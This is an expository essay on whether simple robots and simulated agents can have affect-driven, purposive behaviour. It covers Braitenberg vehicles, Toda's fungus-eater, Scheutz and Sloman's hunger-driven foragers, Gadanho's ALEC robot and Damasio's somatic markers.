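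A longer film would distinguish those two vehicles, since only 3b moves fast in the dark. But the notes from Brown University point out that several different machines can always produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone never reveals the mechanism. Even with the wiring diagram, it may be hard to work out what a vehicle will do. Scott Hotton and Jeff Yoshimi spent ten years on a book that derives the paths of simple vehicles mathematically. According to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024), they needed 250 pages to cover the meandering, spiralling and other patterns, compared with 32 pages for Braitenberg's own introduction to the machines.

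Braitenberg wrote that there is "nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves", but someone who sees purpose in a vehicle can easily assume a mechanism it doesn't have. Vehicle 2b is purposive in the feedback sense, because whenever it veers to one side of the lamp, the difference between its two sensor readings turns it back. Someone who also says that it wants to destroy the lamp is guessing that it represents that outcome, when two crossed wires are enough to explain everything they saw.

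The lesson also limits Braitenberg's own conclusions. Smart quotes Mirolli and Parisi, who say that a machine that reproduces a phenomenon provides a possible explanation of it, but no certainty that nature works the same way. An insect that runs from light might be wired like vehicle 2a, or it might have a far more elaborate mechanism that produces the same behaviour in an empty dish. The vehicles show that fearful-looking behaviour doesn't require cognition, but they don't show whether a particular animal uses it.

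### The miner on Taros

Toda wanted psychologists to study whole agents. In the early 1960s they mostly tested separate mental abilities, for instance by asking people to memorise lists of nonsense syllables. He proposed imagining a complete creature, however simple, that had to do everything for itself. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter from a 1999 textbook by Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, introduces this idea with the fungus-eater, a robot too far from Earth for remote control. Nobody is there to refuel or repair it, and it learns about its surroundings only through its own sensors.

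Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, describe the robot in more detail. It lives alone on the planet Taros and exists to collect uranium ore. It uses energy to move, gets that energy by eating wild fungi, and stops for good when its energy runs out. It has eyes, a mouth and a computer for planning, but no feelings. It stays alive only to mine more ore, and accepts an early death if that would bring in more. Toda and Miyamae point out that it may still look greedy for fungus and keen to survive.

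In the simplest version of the game, the robot moves along a chain of forks and can take only one path at each. With probability *p*, one path holds a fungus and the other a piece of ore; otherwise both are empty. Each step uses one unit of energy, and a fungus provides *a* units. By choosing a fungus, the robot gives up one piece of ore for *a* more steps, on which it can expect to find *pa* pieces. Eating therefore yields more ore on average only if *pa* is greater than 1.

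Suppose that a fungus provides 3 units, the robot starts with 15, and it will break down after 60 steps in any case. If *p* is 0.5, *pa* is 1.5 and the robot should eat first. It stores enough for the rest of its life in about 30 steps, then collects about 15 pieces of ore in the remaining 30. Mining from the start would yield only 7 or 8 pieces before it starved. If *p* is 0.3, *pa* is 0.9 and the robot should ignore every fungus and mine until it starves after 15 steps. This yields 4 or 5 pieces, whereas eating first takes about 50 steps and leaves time to collect only 3.

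The calculation gets harder if fungi and ore turn up independently. Nakahara and Toda (1964), in *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4*, worked out that the right choice then depends both on the robot's store and on how many more fungi it needs to reach the end of its life. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the most ore it can expect to collect in future with a store of *x* and a need for *y* more fungi. When it sees both a fungus and a piece of ore, it should take the fungus if

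*V*(*x* + *a* − 1, *y* − 1) > *V*(*x* − 1, *y*) + 1.

The left side is the robot's prospects after eating, and the right side is its prospects after mining, plus the piece of ore it gains. Comparing the two is planning in the full sense. The early fungus-eater is thus almost the opposite of the yard robot, since it compares futures and has no affect.

Toda and Miyamae asked students at Hokkaido University to play the simple version of the game with an initial store of 15, without telling them when it would end. When *p* was 0.5, the students' choices changed sharply at a store of about 5, with many taking fungus below that level and ore above it. Toda and Miyamae showed that switching at a fixed level is the best strategy when the game is equally likely to stop at any moment and fungi are plentiful enough, though not when the game never ends. A larger store lowers the risk of starving, but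 the game may stop before the player can use it. They suspected that the students had recognised a familiar kind of situation and applied a rule they already had, rather than solving the problem in their heads.

A threshold hunger also provides a fixed level, so Scheutz and Sloman's hunger switch would play the game as well as the planner, without calculating anything, if it had the right setting. Among students who kept to a steady level, the most common level was 5 when *p* was 0.35 and 4 when fungi were more plentiful. A robot with only a hunger switch cannot work out such a change, so a designer, evolution or some form of learning has to make it.

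When *p* is 0.3, the planner ignores fungus however low its store gets, but the hunger switch sends the robot to eat. Students given this value also kept eating, although Toda and Miyamae point out that the best strategy would have put them out of the game early and left them watching others play, which is dull.

### Emotions as survival programs

By the early 1980s, Toda had come to think that evolution had done much of this calculating in advance. According to *Robotics and Emotion* (Pfeifer, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2012), Toda, a theoretical physicist turned psychologist, believed that emotions were a nearly optimal survival mechanism. He now imagined a community of fungus-eaters and gave them "urges". In Pfeifer and colleagues' account, he saw fear in the ancient wilderness as a switch that made someone who suddenly sensed danger stop exploring and look for a way out.

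*From Toda's urge theory to the commitment theory of emotions* (Aubé, 2001) reports that Toda defined urges as built-in routines that make a decision and then carry out the chosen plan. Fear in Toda's theory leads to a search for an escape route, which requires some knowledge of the surroundings, whereas the yard robot's fear only reverses its motors. Toda's late paper *The emotion system and the cognition system* (2006) treats emotion and cognition as two separate systems that interact closely. His theory therefore supports the idea that affect can set an agent's priorities quickly, but gives less support to the idea that affect could produce purposeful action without cognition.

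Toda called these programs rational because they let an organism deal with a critical situation in reasonable time. A fungus-eater that computed the value of every escape route might die before it finished. But evolution fitted the programs to wild environments, and they can be unreliable elsewhere. The yard robot's fear is similarly unreliable in a yard full of flapping sheets.

Aubé found the proposal interesting but untidy, because some of Toda's urges are kinds of behaviour and others are much more abstract. An engineer can write a routine for running away more easily than one for an abstract motive. Still, Kanoh (2021), in *Application of urge system to communication robot*, used the urge system in a robot named Babyloid, as part of work on machines that can look after their own needs, such as their energy supply.

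### In the machine or in the observer's eye

Pfeifer, who worked on artificial intelligence in Zurich, used Toda's robot to question the whole debate about emotion. In *The "Fungus Eater Approach" to Emotion* (1994), he argued that many years of research had produced virtually no consensus, and that psychologists needed a radically different approach. He proposed experimenting with autonomous robots, the "New Fungus Eaters", to look for the foundations of "what one might want to call emotional processes". He thought some of the basic controversies would then disappear.

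A controversy can disappear in this way if it rests on what Pfeifer and Scheier call the *frame-of-reference problem*, the confusion of an observer's description with the mechanism inside the agent. In their example, a friend gets up in a cafeteria and leaves for a class. An observer can describe this as going to class, as avoiding chairs, or as moving the left leg and then the right. The observer chooses how to divide up the behaviour, so the friend need not have an internal module for each part. Likewise, someone who says that an animal has the task of collecting food is summarising the effect of its behaviour, and the animal need not represent any task.

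The same reasoning applies to emotion words. "Fear" may sum up how a robot moves around a room without naming anything inside it. Vehicle 2a, for example, contains two sensors, two motors and two wires, none of which is its fear. It would be pointless to ask whether its affect comes before its cognition, as Zajonc and Lazarus asked about people. Pfeifer's later view makes emotion even harder to locate. In the 2012 symposium, he described emotion and cognition as emerging from the interaction of brain, body and environment, and as spread throughout the organism.

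But some emotion words do refer to something inside the machine, and an engineer can check this by interfering with it. Suppose she holds the yard robot's hunger signal at zero and leaves the battery, the lamp and the yard unchanged. The robot stops turning towards the light. If she holds the signal high while the battery is full, the robot heads for a lamp it doesn't need. The signal has a definite role in control, whatever it is called, and that is enough to meet Scheutz and Sloman's criterion. She could not do the same to 2a, because to change its "fear" she would have to rewire it or move the lamp.

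Real robots have such signals. WAMOEBA-2, built by the WAMOEBA Group at Waseda University, has four "hormone" variables that rise and decay with the robot's evaluation of its own condition. One of them, R-adrenaline, speeds up its cooling fan. An onlooker's comparison of this to sweating might be wrong, but the variable exists and affects the fan either way.

The objection also fails as a general claim about purpose. Two mining robots on Taros, one with a planner and the other with a hunger switch, might behave alike for years while *p* stayed at 0.5. If fungi became scarce and both robots received the new value of *p*, the robot with the planner would stop eating at once, while the other would carry on as before because nothing in it uses *p*. An observer who had called both robots purposeful in the same sense would have been wrong, because this difference existed all along.

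Researchers can learn what a signal does by interfering with it, but this cannot show that anything matters to the robot. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese describes this as the problem of designing a system for which features of the world are significant from its own perspective, not only from that of its designer or an observer. Toda's miner values uranium because Toda decided that it should, and it would collect gravel just as diligently if he had chosen gravel instead.

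## Simulated foragers driven by hunger

Toda decided what his miner would value, whereas in Scheutz and Sloman's simulations, survival and reproduction determine which ways of steering last. Agents that fail to feed themselves die, and agents that feed well leave copies of themselves. The main experiments compare two kinds of agent that differ only in whether they have hunger.

### The world and the steering rule

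The world is a flat surface, usually 800 units by 800. Food appears at random places and vanishes after a while if no agent eats it. Some lethal objects stand still and others move. An agent dies if it runs into one of them, runs into another agent, or runs out of energy. It uses energy even when it stands still, and more when it moves. From the age of 250 updates it can reproduce without a mate. The offspring appear close by, and producing them uses the parent's energy, which occasionally starves the parent.

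Every agent has a "sonar" sensor for lethal objects, a "smell" sensor for food, a touch sensor, and an internal sensor for its energy level. Touching anything except food triggers a reflex that moves the agent away somewhat erratically, which also helps it get unstuck.

For each object in range, the agent computes an arrow pointing towards it, and nearer objects produce stronger arrows. The arrows for lethal objects add up to a vector *S*, and those for food add up to a vector *F*. The agent then moves in the direction

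*D* = *gS* + *hF*,

where *g* and *h* are weights. In the reactive agents both weights are constant. In the affective agents *h* depends on the energy level, so that food attracts them more as their energy falls.

Suppose a lethal object to the east gives *S* a strength of 2, and food to the north gives *F* a strength of 4. If *g* is −1, the object pushes the agent west with a strength of 2. A reactive agent with *h* fixed at 1 heads about 27 degrees west of north, whether it is starving or full. An affective agent with *h* at 2 because it is starving heads only 14 degrees west of north, which takes it closer to the danger. Once it has eaten and *h* has dropped to zero, it goes due west. If *h* falls below zero, it also turns away from the food, as Scheutz and Sloman's well-fed agents tend to do.

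Neither kind of agent remembers where food was or predicts where its next move will take it.

### How many survived

Scheutz and Sloman first put five agents of one kind alone in a world, then five of each kind together in the same world. They did this in seven worlds of increasing danger, with ten runs of 10,000 updates each, and counted the agents alive at the end. A danger level of 20 means 20 still and 20 moving lethal objects.

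| Danger level | Reactive, alone | Affective, alone | Reactive, mixed | Affective, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| 40 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

With only ten runs per world, the averages are rough. At danger levels 5 and 20, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two kinds of agent living alone overlap. But the affective agents do better on average in all seven worlds, and much better in the most dangerous ones.

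Results are more lopsided in the mixed groups. In five of the worlds, the reactive agents died out in every run. They averaged 1.6 survivors at danger level 10, but the reported standard deviation implies that these all came from a single run in which 16 survived. The average of 0.1 at level 20 reflects one surviving agent in one run.

The affective agents do better because they leave food alone when they don't need it. Reactive agents go for any food they can reach, so they crowd around it, which is dangerous where collisions kill. Affective agents spread out after eating, and since offspring appear next to their parents, their young don't have to compete with a crowd at birth.

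The advantage also depends on the food supply. Doubling the supply made it clearer. As Scheutz and Sloman reduced the supply, the advantage slowly shrank, because an agent that waits until it is hungry to look for food starts too late when food is hard to find. At half the original supply or less, neither kind of agent could survive in crowded worlds.

### Good for the agent or good for its descendants

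Scheutz and Sloman also ran the simulation without reproduction, and the result reversed. The reactive agents almost always did slightly better, both in the number alive after a fixed time and in average lifespan. These agents ignored their own energy level, so using more information does not automatically help an agent.

In this world, hunger slightly handicaps the agent that has it, presumably because a sated agent passes up food that it will need later. The agent's descendants benefit because they are born into a less crowded neighbourhood.

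An affective agent is purposive in the feedback sense when it regulates its energy, since a growing shortage strengthens the pull of food until the agent has eaten. Its spreading out is not purposive in that sense, because it has no measure of how crowded its surroundings are for its young, and nothing in it changes to correct the crowding if it persists. To say that sated agents move off to make room for their offspring would be another case of Pfeifer and Scheier's frame-of-reference problem.

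The reactive agents are purposive in the feedback sense too, because they correct their course towards food. An agent with hunger also corrects its energy level, and can ignore food that would otherwise have attracted it.

Hunger helps the individual once there is more than one need. When Scheutz and Sloman made agents depend on water as well as food, the reactive ones could hardly survive even by themselves, and they lost to agents with hunger and thirst even without reproduction. For example, an agent might be full of food but nearly out of water, with food to the north pulling with strength 4 and water to the south with strength 1. With equal fixed weights, it goes north to food it doesn't need. If its hunger weight is 0.1 and its thirst weight is 2, the pulls become 0.4 north and 2 south, so it goes to drink. The agent doesn't know that drinking will relieve its thirst, but two weights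 that follow its two shortages are enough to set its priorities.

### Whether hunger evolves by itself

In these experiments the designers had connected low energy to a stronger attraction to food. To find out whether evolution would produce the same connection, Scheutz and Sloman gave it a random weight at the start and let the weight mutate. A positive weight makes an agent that is low on energy seek food, and a negative one makes it avoid food. At each birth the weight had a one-in-six chance of rising by 0.05 and the same chance of falling by 0.05.

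Hunger evolved in five of ten runs in the empty world and in two of ten at danger level 30. At levels 40 and 50 no affective agents survived. An agent with a random weight usually steers badly, and in the most dangerous worlds it dies before its descendants can improve. A population that starts with a well-set hunger can live at level 50, as the table shows, but no population evolved one there in this experiment.

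Where affective agents survived, each group's average weight was positive, between 0.07 and 0.33. Large weights were unlikely because each run lasted only about 40 generations. Even if selection had kept every increase and no decrease, the expected rise would have been 40 × 1/6 × 0.05, or about 0.33.

In a more gradual version, all the founders were reactive, and each of their offspring had a one-in-four chance of being born with the extra connection, set at random. On average, 17.9 affective agents were alive at the end in the empty world and 1.0 at danger level 50. No reactive agents survived in any run.

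This is a better reason to call the state "hunger" than a programmer's label would be, because the weight could have evolved with either sign. But the designers supplied an energy sensor and a connection that could affect only the attraction to food, so selection only had to find the right sign and a suitable strength. Scheutz and Sloman assume that nature could add such a component, for example by duplicating an existing one.

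### Fear and anger

Scheutz, in *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, applied the same method to emotions. He started with agents that already had hunger and thirst, and added an internal level that rose with each near-collision and then faded, like the yard robot's fear. One mutable weight determined how this level changed the agent's response to obstacles, and another did the same for its response to other agents. If a weight is strongly negative, an agent that has had several near-collisions keeps its distance, and Scheutz calls this state "fear". If the weight is strongly positive, the agent keeps moving towards whatever it nearly hit, and he calls this state "anger". He set the thresholds at about -0.5 for fear and 0.5 for anger, but admitted that any such threshold is problematic.

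After 100,000 updates, or 400 to 500 generations, agents were still alive in eight of the 20 runs. By Scheutz's labels, four of the eight surviving groups had some form of fear and three had some form of anger. One group had both, fearing obstacles and being angry at other agents, and two had neither. The two largest groups, of 23 and 18 agents, feared other agents, but the next largest, with 16, was angry at them.

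Scheutz originally concluded that fear and anger were both likely to evolve. In his 2011 review, he described the same experiment as showing that only fear-like states were likely to evolve. The results from the eight groups don't support so sharp a contrast. He also reported a correlation of −0.97 between a group's size and its attraction to obstacles, but only three of the groups were attracted to obstacles. He does say in the review that later studies with more varied worlds replicated the earlier results, so his revised view may rest on more than these runs.

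A follow-up experiment in *The Evolution of Affective States and Social Control* also produced a mixture. Scheutz began with agents that had no affective states and let all four weights mutate. Hunger evolved most often. Thirst was less common, partly because water was easy to find. In about a third of cases the agents came to fear both obstacles and each other, and those populations were typically large, again because fearful agents spread out. The rest evolved various combinations that included anger.

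Whether anger is useful probably depends on what happens when two agents meet. In the 2001 experiment, running into another agent was fatal, so pressing on was risky. Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, let agents fight over resources and made the angry ones more likely to fight after repeated contact. At the angry agents' best combination of settings, more of them survived than calm ones. The difference was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.09), and the evidence is weaker still because that combination was picked from a range of settings.

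### Small additions that did pay

In the 2002 experiments, Scheutz also made a modest addition to some fearful agents, letting them perceive how afraid the other agent was. Ordinary fearful agents always backed away from a near-collision, even when there was food beside them. The modified agents backed away if their own fear exceeded the other's by a set margin, and otherwise stayed where they were.

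In mixed groups, the agents that could read fear did significantly better than the ordinary ones when the margin was small. With a large margin they lost this advantage, because two of them often stayed put beside the same food. Neither ate, and both grew more afraid and used up energy and water until one became sufficiently more afraid than the other, the food disappeared, or one of them died.

An agent can use another's fear to guess whether the other is about to leave, and Scheutz estimated that these guesses were right about three times in four. The agent's reading of the other's fear resembles a belief, but the agent does not work out what would happen if it stayed. A fixed rule determines from the comparison whether it stays or leaves.

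Memory also helped agents survive. In later simulations that Scheutz describes in the 2011 review, some agents tallied their wins and losses in conflicts and used the tally to decide immediately who should get a disputed item. More of these agents survived than of any other kind tested, including agents with a general tendency towards anxiety or towards conflict. The tally is about as simple as a memory can be, because it contains no record of any particular fight.

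### Agents that plan their routes

If keeping a tally helps an agent, planning might help it more. Scheutz, Sloman and Logan (2000), in *Emotional States and Realistic Agent Behavior*, made agents with different designs compete for survival, and reported that simple affective states can be surprisingly effective under certain conditions. Scheutz and Logan (2001), in *Affective versus Deliberative Agent Control*, and Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2002), in *Steps Towards a Systematic Investigation of Possible Evolutionary Trajectories*, continued the comparison. This work compared reactive and affective agents with "deliberative" ones of varying complexity, which planned routes to collect resources more efficiently.

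According to Scheutz's review, very simple deliberation did not improve overall performance, and it compared even less well once he and his colleagues accounted for the processing it required. His 2004 paper reports that affective agents also did much better than more elaborate planners in a variety of foraging, survival and collecting tasks, provided that the comparison took the processing needed for deliberation into account. Some of these planners used a variant of A\*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial routes first. The variant settles for a route close enough to the shortest. Other planners could correct errors while carrying out a plan or manage several goals.

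Scheutz's reason for charging is that in absolute terms nothing can beat the best possible solution. If emotions are useful because they lead to decent decisions quickly and cheaply, a fair test has to count the expense. A chess program that searches through many continuations will win more games than one that picks moves by something like frustration or pleasure, but it also does far more computing per game. He therefore compares designs by the ratio

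performance ÷ cost,

with both measured for a particular task in a particular environment. Performance might be the average number of survivors. Cost has three parts: maintaining the components of the design, running its processes, and carrying out basic operations such as starting or stopping a process.

The number of survivors per unit of energy can depend heavily on which energy uses are counted. Suppose that 9 affective agents survive in one population and 12 planners in another, and that the hunger circuit uses 1 unit of energy per update while the planner uses 4. If only computing counts, the affective design scores 9 ÷ 1 = 9 and the planner scores 12 ÷ 4 = 3. If the 10 units that every agent uses to move are also counted, the affective design scores 9 ÷ 11, or about 0.82, and the planner scores 12 ÷ 14, or about 0.86, so the planner ranks higher. The second calculation would be more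 accurate for an animal whose muscles use far more energy than its planning does.

Dividing the number of survivors by the cost can also count the energy used for planning twice. If a simulation takes that energy from the agent's own store, the number of survivors already reflects it. Scheutz acknowledges that most of this work used a single overall cost without separating its parts, and he recommends repeating the experiments with a more detailed breakdown.

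Very simple planners did worse even in overall performance, a result that depends on the environment but not on the ratio. Scheutz describes the environments in which affective agents beat the elaborate planners as having little or no structure. Where food appears at random and soon vanishes, and obstacles and rivals keep moving, a route may be out of date before the agent has followed it. An agent that recomputes its direction at every update therefore loses little by having no plan. Its erratic reflex can also free it when it gets stuck, which is part of what a planner would otherwise do.

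A world with lasting structure would be a harder test for an agent driven only by hunger. Suppose that food always grew behind a long wall with one gap at the far end. The agent would press towards the smell, bounce off the wall and try again, and the hungrier it was, the harder it would be for it to move away from the food to reach the gap. An agent that could plan with a map would walk round the wall. Scheutz and Sloman suggested that their results might help to explain why so few species evolved deliberation. That is plausible in a world of drifting obstacles and short-lived food, but many animals also have to deal with nests, paths and water holes that stay in place.

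## A robot with an emotion system, with and without a rule system

Food in Scheutz and Sloman's simulations vanished soon after it appeared, so their agents, which never learned, lost little by forgetting where it had been. A robot whose food stays in place has more to gain from experience. In *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, Sandra Gadanho (2003) tested such a robot with a controller called ALEC (Asynchronous Learning by Emotion and Cognition). ALEC combines a learning emotion system with a small set of explicit rules, and Gadanho could switch off the learning in either part.

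### The robot and its task

The robot is a simulated Khepera, a small machine with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect light and nearby objects. Six of the sensors are at the front and two at the back. The robot moves around a closed maze with lights in two opposite corners. Its battery drains all the time, and faster when the motors work harder.

To recharge, the robot has to bump into a light, which then releases energy for a short time. The robot absorbs the energy through its rear light sensors, so it must quickly turn its back to the light. To get more, it has to hit the light again. After a few releases, the light runs out and goes dark. The light takes longer to recover than the robot can wait, so the robot has to travel to the other corner.

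The robot does not control its wheels directly. It chooses among three behaviours that Gadanho designed by hand, and which Gadanho, in *Emotional and Cognitive Adaptation in Real Environments*, describes as follows:

- *Avoid obstacles*: turn away from the nearest obstacle and move off, or stay still if there is none.
- *Seek light*: head for the nearest light, or stay still if none is visible.
- *Follow walls*: drive forward at full speed until a wall appears, then follow it.

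All three behaviors are unreliable, and following walls sometimes leaves the robot stuck against one. To recharge successfully, the robot might follow walls until a light comes into view, seek the light until it hits it, and then avoid obstacles, which turns its back to the light. The robot is also supposed to avoid collisions, so it has to neglect that goal briefly in order to recharge.

### How the emotion system works

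ALEC's emotion system developed from a controller called EB (for "emotion-based"), described in *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control* (Gadanho and Hallam, 1999). EB computed an emotional state from the robot's sensor readings and internal levels, and used it to decide when the robot should interrupt what it was doing. Gadanho later replaced the emotional state with a simpler set of goals. With this second version, EBII, the robot kept slightly more energy and had fewer collisions than with EB. EBII became ALEC's emotion system, which therefore has no component for fear or anger, only the evaluation and interruption that Gadanho took from theories of emotion.

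The system monitors three homeostatic variables on a scale from 0 to 1. *Energy* is the battery level, *welfare* falls when the robot is in a collision, and *activity* falls when it stays still. Each variable is in a target, recovery or danger state. Energy, for example, leaves its target state when it drops to 0.6 and returns only when it rises to 0.9. It enters the danger state when it falls below 0.2.

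From these variables the system calculates a single number, the robot's well-being, which serves as its reward:

*W* = 0.6*s* + Σ*wc* + 0.2Σ*wp*

The first term depends on the robot's overall condition. If every variable is on target or improving, *s* is 1. Otherwise *s* is minus the largest weighted shortfall. The two sums run over the three variables, whose weights *w* are 1.0 for energy, 0.6 for welfare and 0.4 for activity. The value of *c* depends on the change of state. For instance, it is 1 for a return to the target and −1 for a fall into danger. The value of *p* depends on a cue that a change may be coming, and lies between −1 and 1.

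Suppose energy has fallen to 0.45 and is still falling, while the other variables are on target. Energy is 0.45 below the optimal range, half the largest possible shortfall, so *s* is −0.5 and *W* is −0.3. A strong cue that energy is available would add 0.2 to *W*. Once the robot is charging, its energy is improving, so *s* becomes 1 and *W* rises to 0.6. *W* briefly reaches 1.6 when energy gets back to 0.9.

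The robot continues its current behaviour until a variable changes state or a cue suggests that one may soon do so, and then it chooses again. The cues for energy are a marked change in the brightness of a light and a change in the energy available nearby. Another cue is that the robot has hardly moved for a long time. Gadanho calls these cues predictions, but she built them in, so the robot doesn't have to learn that a bright light may lead to energy.

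The robot does have to learn which behaviour to choose. It uses Q-learning, a standard method for learning cached values by trial and error. Neural networks estimate the value of each behaviour from six inputs: the three variables, the light intensity, the density of obstacles and the energy available. The value covers all the reward that should follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each behaviour, the estimate moves towards

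*r* + γ × (the best value in the new situation),

where *r* is the reward just received and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If hitting a light brings a reward of −0.4, turning away next is worth 1.5, and γ is 0.9, the value of hitting the light moves towards −0.4 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.95. The robot can thus come to favour a collision that lowers its well-being at the time. It usually picks the behaviour with the highest value, but sometimes tries another.

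### What the rules add

Neural networks tend to treat similar situations alike. If turning away works well in one situation and badly in another that looks much the same, the network may learn a middling value for both. Gadanho added the rules, adapted from Sun and Peterson's CLARION model, to correct such errors.

Each rule gives a range for every input and a behaviour to carry out when all the inputs are within their ranges. In one of Gadanho's examples, the robot should avoid obstacles if its energy is at least 0.6, its welfare is at most 0.6 and obstacle density is at least 0.8. The robot creates a rule after a behaviour succeeds. In the version that worked best, ALEC II, success means a variable has returned to its target or left the danger state.

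The robot then keeps a record of how each rule performs. Its estimate of the success rate is

(successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2),

so seven successes and one failure give 0.8. If this rate is more than four times what the same behaviour achieves across all situations, the robot tries to extend the rule to neighbouring situations. If it is less than twice as high, the robot narrows the rule or deletes it. There is room for 100 rules. When a rule applies, it adds 1.0 to the value of the behaviour it recommends, which makes that behaviour more likely without forcing the choice.

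The rules cover only the effect of the next choice. A rule can form for a behaviour that brings energy back to its target, but the earlier trip to the light does not itself restore energy, so no rule forms for it on that basis. The robot has to rely on the networks to choose that trip.

Gadanho ran each version of the controller in 100 trials of 3 million steps. The table gives averages for ALEC II over the last 500,000 steps of each trial.

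| Learning switched on | Reward | Energy | Steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and cognitive | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.74% |
| Emotional only | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.21% |
| Cognitive only | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.83% |
| None | −0.33 | 0.25 | 1.20% |

The robot with both kinds of learning earned the most reward, kept the most energy, and learned faster than the robot with emotional learning alone. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals for reward and energy don't overlap with those of the other robots, but the intervals for collisions overlap, so the drop in collisions from 1.21 to 0.74 per cent is less certain.

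Compared with no learning, emotional learning alone raised the reward by 0.50 and cognitive learning alone by 0.33, but together they raised it by only 0.64. The two systems probably duplicate some of each other's effects. The combined gain may also be limited because the reward can't stay much above 0.6 for long, however well the robot behaves.

### Knowing when to choose again

Gadanho also removed parts of the emotion system one at a time, with no rules in place. When energy no longer counted towards the reward, the average energy level fell from 0.61 to 0.03. When activity no longer counted, the robot moved only when its energy was low and there was no light nearby.

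Leaving the energy cues out of the reward did no harm in the end, with energy averaging 0.62. But when the cues no longer interrupted the robot's behaviour, energy fell to 0.00, because nothing prompted the robot to choose again as it came near a light or as energy became available. It travelled around the maze until its battery was flat.

A robot with both kinds of learning also did badly when it chose at fixed intervals. It averaged 0.09 for energy and −0.50 for reward, worse than the robot in the table that learned nothing. Gadanho attributes this to the many steps at which nothing important happens. They give the networks so many similar examples that the networks lose what they learned from the rare, important ones.

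Good timing may help even a robot that has learned nothing. A robot that picked a behaviour at random every 35 steps averaged 0.02 for energy, while the robot with interruptions but no learning averaged 0.25. The comparison is rough because untrained networks may not choose entirely at random.

### What the comparison measures

All four robots have the same goals, and the table compares ways of learning to meet them. The robot with emotional learning only scores 0.17, the robot with cognitive learning only scores nothing, and the robot with both scores 0.31, but these scores do not compare pure emotion with pure cognition. The robot with emotional learning only has much more than affect, because it learns from experience and the value it gives to hitting a light depends on a recharge it has yet to receive. The robot with cognitive learning only still has its homeostatic variables and interruptions.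 Without the variables, it could not tell which behaviours had succeeded, so it would never form a rule.

The labels are also open to question. Gadanho calls the networks emotional because they sum up how good each option has proved without recording why, but very similar networks form the lower level of CLARION, a model of cognition.

ALEC's rules don't supply reasons either. Gadanho describes explicit knowledge of cause and effect as knowledge that action *A* in situation *S* leads to *X*. Her rules record the situation, the behaviour and a success rate, but not which variable improved. The robot therefore doesn't represent an outcome that it could value, so its recharging is purposive but not goal-directed. Gadanho suggests that later versions could add more specific knowledge and use it for planning.

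The robot with no learning is a poor test of an affect-only agent, though it might seem the closest to one. The yard robot's designer connected its hunger to its steering. In Gadanho's robot, a low battery lowers the reward and can trigger a new choice, but nothing connects a low battery with seeking light until the robot learns. A designer could have wired the robot to seek light when its energy is low, avoid obstacles when energy is available and otherwise follow walls. Such a robot might recharge fairly well without learning, but the table doesn't include one.

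### Whether learning is already cognition

If learning counts as cognition, even Gadanho's purely "emotional" learner has some. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent must control what it does, which requires that the mechanism behind its behaviour belong to the agent. He holds that an agent comes to own this mechanism by learning.

Räz illustrates the argument with a game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and a defender blocks it by moving the same way. One defender has to learn what the arrows mean. For each arrow, it starts with a weight of 1 on each move, and it chooses moves in proportion to their weights. In the basic version, each successful block adds 1 to that move's weight for that arrow. After eight successful blocks in response to the right arrow, the defender moves right with probability 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9 when it sees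 that arrow again.

A second defender is wired to follow the arrows and blocks every attack. A third always moves at random. Räz thinks that only the learner might count as an agent, and only a rudimentary one, although the wired defender blocks more attacks. If the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the wired defender fails every time from then on, while a learner that gradually forgets old lessons can recover.

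By Räz's argument, the yard robot is not an agent, however well it keeps itself charged, while Gadanho's robot becomes something like one as it learns. But his argument concerns who owns the mechanism, and he points out that his learner has no representation of reasons or intentions. Even if he is right that agency requires learning, it doesn't follow that learning is cognition. That depends on the definition, since his learner and Gadanho's both have cognition in Byrne's broad sense but not in Webb's.

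Ownership in Räz's sense also depends on an agent's history, but purpose need not. Suppose an engineer copies the trained networks from one of Gadanho's robots into a new robot. The new robot has never learned anything, but it hits the lights and turns its back to them just as the first one does. If the first robot's behaviour is purposive, so is the copy's. If the engineer also copies the learning method, both robots can adapt when the maze changes.

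### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

Gadanho compares her robot's learned values to signals that the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed to explain a problem in some of his patients. They had plenty of knowledge but seemed to lack the emotions that normally go with it, which is almost the reverse of the yard robot's problem. According to Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), observations like these helped interest computer scientists in emotion.

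The best-known patient is a man whom Damasio calls Elliot. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) calls him EVR. He had been responsible at home and at work until, at 35, an operation for a brain tumour left damage on both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. He became too unreliable and disorganised to keep a job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, and his marriage of many years ended. After a short relationship with a disreputable partner, he ended up living with his parents. Yet he did at least as well as other people on almost every standard test of language, intelligence and attention.

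In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) noticed that such patients also express and feel less emotion than one would expect, and proposed that this helps to explain their bad decisions. Suppose a man is thinking about lending money to a charming acquaintance. He remembers relevant facts and imagines how the loan might turn out. If an earlier loan ended badly, the ventromedial cortex also reactivates the bodily state that went with it, in the body or only in the brain's representation of the body. This state, called a *somatic marker*, marks the imagined outcome as bad, sometimes without his awareness, so he can drop the idea and reason about better ones. Without markers, his options would seem almost equal, and he would have to work through them all by logic.

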